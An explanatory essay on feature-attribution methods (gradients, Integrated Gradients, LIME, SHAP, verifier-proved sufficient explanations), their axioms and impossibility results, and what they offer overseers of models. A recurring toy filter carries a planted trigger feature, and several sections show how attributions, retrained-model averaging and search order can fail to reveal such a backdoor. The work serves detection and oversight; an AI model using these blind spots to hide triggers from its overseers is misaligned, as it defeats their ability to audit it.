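# Provable guarantees for feature attributions and what they give overseers

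## Feature attributions and what a guarantee about one says

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much the model's output depended on it, or simply marks whether the output depended on it. These parts, or features, can be pixels or patches of an image, words of a text or columns of a table. People mostly encounter attributions as heatmaps laid over a picture. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, asked why a standard image classifier gave "cow" as a label for a photograph of sheep. Their map highlighted the one black sheep in the flock, as the network had recognised only the white ones as sheep.

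Developers use such maps to debug models, usually without a theorem that connects the particular heatmap to what the model does. Attribution without a proved property of the individual explanation is heuristic saliency. A smaller literature offers methods that come with a proof, for example that the marked features are enough to determine the output, or that the map will stay the same under small edits of the input. These guarantees should matter most to overseers, meaning anyone whose job is to catch harmful model behaviour, such as a developer's audit team, an outside evaluator, a regulator or an automated monitor. Whether they do depends on exactly what each one proves, and explaining that requires first describing where the scores come from.

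### How four standard methods get their scores

Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to highlight the areas of an image that bear on a given class. The score of feature i is |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the model's output f changes when that feature changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the scores of all features. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) points out that the resulting maps are noisy and can highlight irrelevant features. Small changes to the input can also alter the maps substantially.

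A slope at one point also misses any effect that has already run its course. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

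IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The usual baseline is a black picture for images and a zero vector in place of the word embeddings for text. In practice, the sum takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

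LIME works from the outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model as a black box: they switch off random selections of words or image patches, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a simple linear model g to the answers. If z records which parts a copy has kept, the fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with weights π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly copies far from the original stop counting. At most K features may carry a nonzero coefficient in g, and those coefficients are the attribution. All those model runs cost time: in 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

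SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order; the score of feature i is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S, with the absent ones averaged out. There are 2ᵈ sets to evaluate, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put out of reach beyond about 20 features, so everyday implementations sample. The best known, Kernel SHAP, turns out to be LIME with different weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the weight (d − 1)/(C(d, |z|)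 · |z| · (d − |z|)), with |z| the number of parts present and C(d, |z|) the number of ways to choose them, makes the regression return exact Shapley values when it runs over all masks. LIME's own weights, which its designers picked by hand, do not.

### Masks, masking and the baseline

Many guarantees apply to a set of features, so the scores must first be converted into a set. The common method, which *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also uses, is a top-k mask, which gives the k highest-scoring features a 1 and all others a 0. Someone has to choose k. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, sets it to the average length of the human-marked passages. Whatever the value of k, the mask discards much of the information in the scores,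 since a feature that just misses the cutoff gets the same 0 as one the model ignores entirely.

To test a mask, one runs the model on only the features it marks, or on all the others. This requires masking the unwanted features, which means replacing them with a fixed value such as zero, grey or a special mask token. The masked input is x ⊙ α, the input multiplied feature by feature with the mask α. The replacement value also gives the model information. Petsiuk and colleagues note that pasting an oval patch of a photograph onto a blank canvas may lead a classifier to label it "balloon". Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but when the blurred region is small, a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings, so blurring removes hardly any information.

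The choice of baseline raises the same problem. Sarpong and Commey use the product f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the rise in output from a different starting point. Such choices probably explain much of the disagreement between methods in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

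### Faithfulness and how to test for it

When two maps disagree, we want to know which is right. The usual term for this is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and uses an invented example to show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking highlights appear only when the model is correct. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Neither human approval nor improved human performance is therefore evidence of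 faithfulness.

Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable, since an explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong somewhere. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead, including some way to tell whether the explanation of a specific decision deserves confidence. A proved guarantee could be read as one answer to that request, though for a much narrower property than faithfulness in general. Most of the field uses a few numerical tests.

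The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes pixels from the image, highest score first, and follows the probability of the predicted class on the way down:

deletion = ∫₀¹ p(s) ds

Here p(s) is the probability once the top share s of the pixels has gone. A small area means a steep early drop, which counts in the map's favour. DeYoung and colleagues use two one-step versions for text. Let r be the marked words and m the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

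comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because removing the marked words weakens the model's prediction, and low on the sufficiency score, because keeping only those words does not. Both scores are averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words, to avoid relying on a single k. The name "sufficiency" is misleading here, because the score checks only one replacement, in which all the other words are missing. When verification researchers prove that an explanation is sufficient, they prove that the output stays the same whatever allowed values the other features take.

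Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the scores themselves, with no mask in between. They subtract a random alteration I from the input and compare the change that the map φ predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

A lower score is better, but which map scores lowest depends on which alterations one draws, and each method does best under alterations that match its own assumptions. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is best for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time. They also prove that for a particular distribution over random subsets of features, the best map multiplied by the input gives the Shapley values.

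Their other measure leaves the model's output aside and asks how far the map can move when the input moves by at most r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A low value doesn't show that a map is informative, because a map that is identical for every input scores zero, the best possible value, yet carries no information about the model.

All tests that remove or alter features raise a deeper worry. A model's confidence may collapse on a half-erased image because its training data contained nothing similar. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish the effects of unnatural altered inputs, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Research on certified explanations has the same motive, and proves properties of an explanation that tests can only check on samples.

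### Smoothing

Proofs about a large neural network are hard to come by, because its output can jump when the input barely changes. One trick recurs in much of the literature: give up on the original model and prove something about a tamer relative. Take many copies of the input, alter each at random, run the model on all of them and average the answers (or take a majority vote). The outcome is a smoothed model. In the notation of Jin and colleagues,

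f̃(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

where the x⁽ⁱ⁾ are the N altered copies.

Random masking shows why averaging helps. Suppose each masked copy of the input keeps any given feature with probability 0.1 and blanks it otherwise. Changing one feature then affects only one copy in ten, so the average score of a class, which lies between 0 and 1, can move by at most 0.1. Say the smoothed model gives one class 0.85 and the only other class 0.15. Changing three features can lower the first class's score to 0.55 at worst, which keeps it ahead. Changing four might lower it to 0.45. The prediction therefore provably survives any three changes, and three is the certified radius, the largest size of change for which the argument holds. The argument doesn't depend on how the underlying network works.

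The same reasoning applies to Gaussian noise on pixels, and to attribution maps as well as predictions. SmoothGrad, a popular way to clean up saliency maps, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, as long as the gradients keep their signs.

The model in the example works from a tenth of the features, so it will often be wrong. Heavier smoothing gives a larger radius but reduces accuracy. Jin and colleagues add that the radius is often conservative, because it is based on a worst-case bound for the whole model, while the question concerns only one neighbourhood of one input.

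### Four questions for every guarantee

Abstracts tend to make theorems about attributions sound stronger than they are. A reader can usually see how much a theorem guarantees by checking which model it holds for, which changes to the input it covers, whether it covers all of those changes or only most, and whether it concerns the attribution map or the model's output.

Smoothing makes it easy to overlook which model a guarantee covers. A proof about the smoothed model f̃ applies only to f̃. If a company certifies the explanations of a smoothed classifier but deploys the original, the certificate doesn't apply to the model its customers use. The company can deploy the smoothed version instead, but that reduces accuracy and requires many model runs per answer.

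Proofs in the literature cover different kinds of changes to the input, such as revealing a few more features on top of a mask, letting every unmarked feature take any value in some range, or changing all pixels by a tiny amount. A guarantee against one kind gives no protection against another. The altered inputs may also be unrealistic. For example, a proof over images that are nine-tenths grey may be correct even though no user will submit such images. It is a worse problem if the inputs that matter lie outside the range the proof covers.

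A guarantee can cover all small additions to an attribution or only most of them. Jin and colleagues show a photograph of a loggerhead turtle for which LIME selects a set of patches that preserves the classifier's answer. Adding three particular patches changes the answer to "coral reef". One such counterexample disproves what they call hard stability, which here means that no addition of up to three patches changes the answer. The stability rate, the share of additions that leave the answer unchanged, may still be high. Which of the two an overseer should want depends on where the changes come from. A high stability rate is useful against accidental changes, but an opponent who can choose the patches will pick ones that change the answer.

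The fourth question exposes the problem with the constant map, which never changes and is therefore uninformative. Proving that a heatmap is stable under small changes to the input is a result about the heatmap alone, and even the constant map can be proved stable. Only a proof that the marked features hold the prediction in place gives direct evidence of what the model relies on. Stability proofs may still be useful for other reasons, for instance against someone who doctors an image to spoil its explanation.

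### What overseers need

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a text classifier. They had trained it to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. They also cite a medical model, from work by Kaufman and colleagues, whose data had the patient's ID number strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An accuracy score doesn't reveal either problem, but a list of the most important features would make both easy to see.

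These cases are favourable because the telltale feature was present in ordinary data, so any sample of explanations would turn it up, and it was absurd enough for a reader to notice. An overseer has to find behaviour that nobody has described, and that somebody may have deliberately hidden, on inputs the overseer may never have seen. An attribution explains one prediction on one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that being accurate near that input does not imply being accurate for the model as a whole. The list of features can also limit which reasons an attribution can express. In their example, a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no selection of image patches can express that reason because the tone is in all of them.

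The toy filter, a model small enough to check by hand, makes these demands concrete. It takes four yes/no features, a, b, c and t, and returns "approve" if t = 1 or if both a = 1 and b = 1. Otherwise it returns "reject". Here a and b represent two legitimate checks that a request should pass, c a detail the filter ignores, and t a code phrase that someone has planted. The feature t is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a hidden behaviour. The filter approves ten of the sixteen possible inputs.

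Two of the sixteen inputs serve as test cases, with features in the order (a, b, c, t). P = (1, 1, 1, 1) contains the trigger and also passes both checks, and the filter approves it. Q = (1, 0, 1, 0) lacks the trigger and fails the check on b, and the filter rejects it. An overseer who happens to try only inputs with t = 0, such as Q, will find that the filter always enforces the checks on a and b.

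## Axioms: what Shapley values and Integrated Gradients guarantee, and what they cannot

Many practitioners prefer SHAP and Integrated Gradients to plain gradients because both come with theorems. These theorems establish that each method's scores have certain properties, the axioms, for every model and every input. They do not establish what an overseer can infer from the scores, and much of the theory since 2022 has been about how little that can be.

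### Four axioms

Let φᵢ(f) be the score of feature i when a method explains model f at input x against baseline x′. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

Σ φᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′)

When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.3 stands for 0.3 units of output. Shapley values satisfy completeness because, when features are added one at a time, the resulting changes in output sum to the total change, whatever the order. For Integrated Gradients, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus if the model is reasonably smooth. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Lerma and Lucas disproved the original, more general version of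 this result.

Linearity means that the explanation of a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their explanations:

φᵢ(αf + βg) = α·φᵢ(f) + β·φᵢ(g)

If a developer deploys the average of ten networks, for instance, averaging the ten attributions gives the attribution of the deployed system.

The remaining two axioms use v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that make the same difference to every set, and the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never makes any:

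symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ

dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0

For a given v, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four. Integrated Gradients also satisfies versions of all four, but the two methods can disagree because Integrated Gradients scales all features up together instead of switching them on one by one. For f = x₁² · x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓.

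The dummy axiom looks the most useful for oversight, but what it guarantees depends on how v treats absent features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that a feature the model never uses scores exactly zero if absent features take their values from reference inputs. Swapping an unused feature for its reference value leaves every output unchanged, so its contributions are all zero. Other versions of SHAP average over data that match the input on the features present. Suppose that c equals t in all the data the toy filter meets. Learning that c = 1 then reveals that t = 1, and by symmetry c gets the same score as t, although the filter ignores c. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that reference inputs create impossible combinations of features, while conditioning on the data measures the information a feature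 carries rather than the model's use of it. An overseer who wants to know what the model uses has reason to choose reference inputs despite the impossible combinations.

### The toy filter's scores

For the input P = (1, 1, 1, 1) with an all-zero baseline, only the order in which a, b and t arrive matters. The filter switches to "approve" when t arrives or when a and b are both present, whichever happens first. Of the six orders, t causes the switch in the four where it comes first or second. In the order a, b, t, b causes it, and in the order b, a, t, a does. The Shapley values are therefore t = 2/3, a = b = 1/6 and c = 0. The values add up to 1, a and b get equal scores, and c, which the filter ignores, gets nothing. An overseer who saw these scores would look into t at once.

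On Q = (1, 0, 1, 0) every score is zero, because only a and c differ from the baseline and neither produces an approval, alone or together. Setting either t or b to 1 would flip the decision. The scores satisfy all four axioms but do not reveal the trigger.

Other baselines give Q different scores:

| Baseline for Q | a | b | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all sixteen inputs | 1/12 | −7/24 | 0 | −5/12 |
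| Average over the eight inputs with t = 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline includes inputs with the trigger, the trigger's absence from Q counts heavily against approval, so t's score is large in magnitude. But reference data usually come from ordinary use. If none of the reference inputs contain the trigger, t has the same value in Q as in all of them, and its score is zero however the filter would respond to the trigger.

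### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every complete and linear method is subject to this kind of failure. The method needs to be linear only for models that add up one function per feature.

They treat the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose an overseer wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by at most δ from its value in x and the other features stay put. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays flat, and the alternative that it rises. The overseer computes the attribution Φ(f), looks at nothing else, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(Φ(f)). Two numbers grade the test, as they would a medical one:

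specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models where the null hypothesis is true

sensitivity = the smallest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models where the alternative is true

Both numbers describe the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores ½ on each, and someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method, no choice of h does better:

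specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It rests on two assumptions. First, feature j must vary continuously around x, and the baseline must put some weight outside the window that extends δ on either side of x. A black image or a training set nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that any behaviour inside the window can continue outside it in straight-line pieces. ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition at moderate size.

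The one-feature case is enough to see why the theorem holds, because completeness alone then fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). Suppose the input x is 1, the baseline x′ is 0, and the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A returns 0 everywhere. Model B returns −x/9 between 0 and 0.9, and x − 1 from 0.9 upwards. Within the window, A is flat and B rises with slope 1, but both return 0 at the input and the baseline, so both score 0. Any rule h the overseer uses therefore gives the same answer for both. If it rejects with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Changing the curve outside the window can produce any score for any behaviour inside it. The argument extends to many features by linearity, because in an additive model the score of feature j depends only on that feature's part of the model.

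So a zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't prove that raising the feature would raise the output. People do draw such conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival hazard ratio.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity.

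### What the theorem leaves open

For simple models, the scores can be fully informative. If f is linear, a complete and linear method gives each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline, so the overseer can calculate the slope. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends this result to smooth models. Under a few further conditions, every such method gives scores close to the gradient times the input, and the error shrinks as the model's curvature decreases.

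Gradients are also useful for questions about very small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough window, a test on the plain gradient distinguishes a nearly flat output from a steeper one with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing on the same task because their scores still depend on a distant baseline. The gradient loses its advantage once the window is wide enough for the slope to change.

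The theorem does not cover methods that don't satisfy the two axioms. One example is the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal components of language models. Only the relative scores matter, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and their sum cannot track the change in output. The impossibility proof therefore does not apply, but that does not prove the method works. The proof also does not cover SHAP with conditional averages, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

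The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns the worst case rather than the average. A single model in the class is enough to make a test fail the theorem's standard, and training may rarely produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues examined how often attributions fail in a simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with n at least 2, drawing a from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline centred on zero, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. This happens because the slope there is positive once a exceeds 1/n, but the attribution turns positive only once a exceeds a threshold above 2.

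They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Average test accuracy on the seven classification tasks was between 80 and 100 per cent. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to a tenth of its range in each direction, and recorded the output. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output varied more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases.

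Across 40 decision thresholds, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones, because each feature was a single pixel, which probably has little effect on a classifier by itself, and because the SHAP software masked pixels in groups.

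The practical advice of Bilodeau and colleagues is to define the question and then query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether the output rises by at least ε when one feature increases by up to δ, and the model's slope never exceeds L. With n random queries, their test has specificity 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark require about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. On the toy filter, flipping each feature of Q in turn takes four queries and finds both b and t. The same search would miss a trigger that needs twenty particular words at once, unless the overseer already suspected which words.

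### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Everything so far concerns one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit that appears when a developer trains the same kind of model several times on data with collinear features, meaning features that correlate with each other. They look at rankings of features by overall importance, for example by the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset, and ask for three properties:

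- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. Suppose a ranking of credit data had all three properties, and income and debt-to-income ratio were in the same correlated group. The ranking must order the two because it is complete, say with income first. It must keep that order for all models because it is stable. But some model relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, and a ranking faithful to that model must put the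 ratio first, which contradicts the fixed order.

The proof almost restates the definitions, so the result's importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds. The property is nearly unavoidable when two features are statistically interchangeable, because swapping them inside a model yields an equally accurate model with their importances exchanged. The evidence for real data is a survey by Caraker and colleagues, which found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Their formulas for the ratio between two correlated features' importances are less reliable. For boosted decision trees with a feature correlation of 0.9, the idealised theory predicts a ratio of 5.26, but they measured 1.99 with the shallowest trees and 1.30 with trees of depth three.

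"Stable" in this theorem means stable across equally good models from different training runs, not under small edits to the input. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and accepting ties between collinear features, which brings reversals below 1 per cent. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but it can mislead an overseer responsible for one deployed model. If that model alone contained a planted trigger, averaging its SHAP values with those of clean models would dilute the evidence of it. For that overseer, faithfulness to the deployed model matters more than agreement across retrained models.

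### The symbolic critique of SHAP

Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors use formal logic to argue that even exact Shapley values can give zero to relevant features and substantial scores to irrelevant ones, a criticism of SHAP first made in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation, a set of features that fixes the output and from which none can be removed without losing that guarantee. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to fix the prediction, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that it is never needed to change the prediction either.

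*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model of two yes/no features. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output and x₂ is irrelevant. If absent features are averaged over all inputs, adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These contributions cancel, so x₁ scores 0, while x₂ scores 1/4. *Null importance* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms: adding a feature can raise or lower the expected output, so a Shapley value of zero may hide large effects of opposite sign.

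The toy filter shows both errors on Q, where b and t are relevant and a and c are not. The all-zero baseline assigns zero attribution to b and t, and averaging over all sixteen inputs assigns 1/12 to a.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for yes/no functions with any number of variables. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant feature has the largest score. To answer the objection that such functions are contrived, Huang and Marques-Silva examined two published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, some irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 151 of 768 possible inputs (19.7 per cent). In a textbook tree for judging ripeness, this happened on 82 of 486 (16.8 per cent). Létoffé and colleagues have since built continuous functions for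 which Shapley values fail in the same way.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that relevance and attribution measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva report this objection and answer that they cannot imagine a meaning under which a decisive feature could score zero without misleading people. The toy filter suggests one, since the score of 1/12 for a reflects that a = 1 makes approval more likely on average while b and t are still unknown. This is true of the filter, but it doesn't explain why the filter rejected Q. The critics have a stronger case against the way people describe the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of the method, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for a feature that makes no difference to any v(S), which is a much stronger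 condition than being irrelevant to one prediction.

"Importance" can also mean a statistical link to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* faults SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients for crediting suppressor variables, which lack this link but help a model cancel noise in other features. An overseer would still want those variables listed, since the model uses them.

A second defence of SHAP is that it gets results. Létoffé and colleagues quote SHAP users who concede its limitations but point to discoveries published in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations. They reply, fairly, that popularity cannot establish rigour, but their own experiments don't settle the matter. They compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a tool built on their logical definition, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Average overlap was 0 on MNIST and 0.84 on the small iris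 dataset, yet they sum up the results as "essentially no correlation". They also didn't test which ranking helps people make better decisions.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on the choice of v. Some defenders argue that the critique applies to one definition of SHAP and that fixed baselines might escape it. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that baselines did worse in their initial experiments. But *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) also keeps Shapley's formula and blames the v that SHAP uses in it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) distinguishes this fault from most earlier complaints, which concerned the software rather than the theory. The proposed repair sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and to 0 otherwise. On P, the toy filter's scores are then the same as under the all-zero baseline. On Q, where a set is sufficient only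 if it contains both b and t, the new scores are b = t = ½ and a = c = 0, so the trigger gets a nonzero score even though Q doesn't contain it.

The repair requires deciding whether a set of features is sufficient. For complex models, nuSHAP checks this only on a sample of inputs. If no input in the sample has t = 1, b alone passes as sufficient on Q, and the score of t falls back to zero.

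## Proving with a verifier that the named features are enough

A verifier covers every input in a region, whereas nuSHAP relies on a sample. Given a neural network, a region of inputs and an unwanted output, a verifier either proves that no input in the region produces that output or returns one that does. Engineers mostly use verifiers to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its classification, but verifiers can also prove that a few features are enough to determine a prediction.

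### Sufficiency over a region

Let f be a classifier, x an input with n features, S a set of features and R(x) the region of allowed inputs around x. Write (x_S; z) for the input that agrees with x on the features in S and with z on all others. S is a sufficient explanation if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in R(x)

Early work let the features outside S take any value at all. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, consider this unrealistic and unnecessary, and most later experiments share their choice of a small box around the input:

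R(x) = {z : |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i}

With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 lets each free pixel change by up to 5 per cent of its range. If the output is a number rather than a class, it may change by at most a tolerance δ.

The set of all n features is always sufficient but gives the overseer no information, so researchers look for minimal explanations. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. Adding a feature to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing another feature leaves fewer inputs to check. Therefore, if removing any single feature makes a set insufficient, removing any group of features does too.

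### How a verifier reaches a proof

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. The input is (0, 1, 1), and they test whether features 2 and 3 are enough to guarantee the prediction. They hold those two features fixed and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals forward through the network puts the score of class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score of class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 wins whatever the value of the first feature, so {2, 3} is sufficient.

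In larger networks the intervals widen from layer to layer until they overlap and the result is inconclusive. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. A complete verifier picks one such neuron and recomputes the intervals twice, once for a positive input and once for a negative one. Repeating this for more neurons eventually gives an exact answer, but each one can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete. An incomplete verifier skips the case splitting and sometimes returns "unknown", but any proof it reports is as valid as a complete verifier's.

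### Remove and verify

The standard algorithm makes a single pass over the features:

1. Start with S = all features.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the verifier whether S without i is still sufficient.
3. If it is, drop i from S for good. If it is not, keep i for good.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

Wu and colleagues built their VeriX system on this algorithm and illustrate it with nine features, tested in order. The algorithm drops features 1, 2 and 3 because the verifier proves that varying them can't change the prediction. When feature 4 can vary too, the verifier finds an input with a different prediction, so the algorithm keeps feature 4. It also keeps 5 and 8 and drops 6, 7 and 9, which leaves {4, 5, 8}. Dropped features can still vary in every later test, so the final proof covers all joint changes to the six dropped features.

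One pass over the features is enough to make the explanation subset-minimal. When feature 4 failed its test, only three other features were free. Six are free by the end, including those three, so freeing feature 4 as well would still allow the input that changed the prediction. The algorithm can return these inputs to the overseer without extra computation, one for each feature in the explanation.

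When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm treats it as a no and keeps the feature. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may include features it doesn't need. In Wu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, switching from a complete to an incomplete verifier increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331 and cut the time from 175 seconds to 106.

### Why the order matters

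On the toy filter's input P = (1, 1, 1, 1), fixing t = 1 guarantees approval whatever values the other features take, and so does fixing a = 1 and b = 1. So {t} and {a, b} are both minimal sufficient explanations, but a single run of the algorithm returns only one of them.

Suppose the run tries to free t first. The filter still approves because a and b are fixed at 1, so t is dropped. Freeing a as well would allow a = 0 and t = 0, which the filter rejects, so a stays. b stays for the same reason, and c is dropped. The answer, {a, b}, is correct, minimal and proven, but it omits the trigger. If a or b comes before t, the answer is {t}. In a random order, t comes before both a and b one time in three.

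VeriX orders the features by sensitivity. It changes each feature alone, measures how far the model's confidence falls, and starts with the features that matter least. This doesn't help on P, where changing any one feature leaves the approval in place and all four sensitivities are zero. On images, the sensitivity order gives smaller explanations. Wu and colleagues got 181 pixels with it and 294 with a random order on digits, and 357 and 384 on traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues tried three orders on a digit classifier from the annual neural network verification competition. Sensitivity gave 153 pixels on average, Shapley values gave 176, and going through the pixels in sequence gave 231.

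Searching for the smallest explanation would remove the dependence on order, except where several explanations tie for smallest. On P, the search would return {t}, but this is partly luck. If the trigger needed three features at once, the search would return the two legitimate checks instead.

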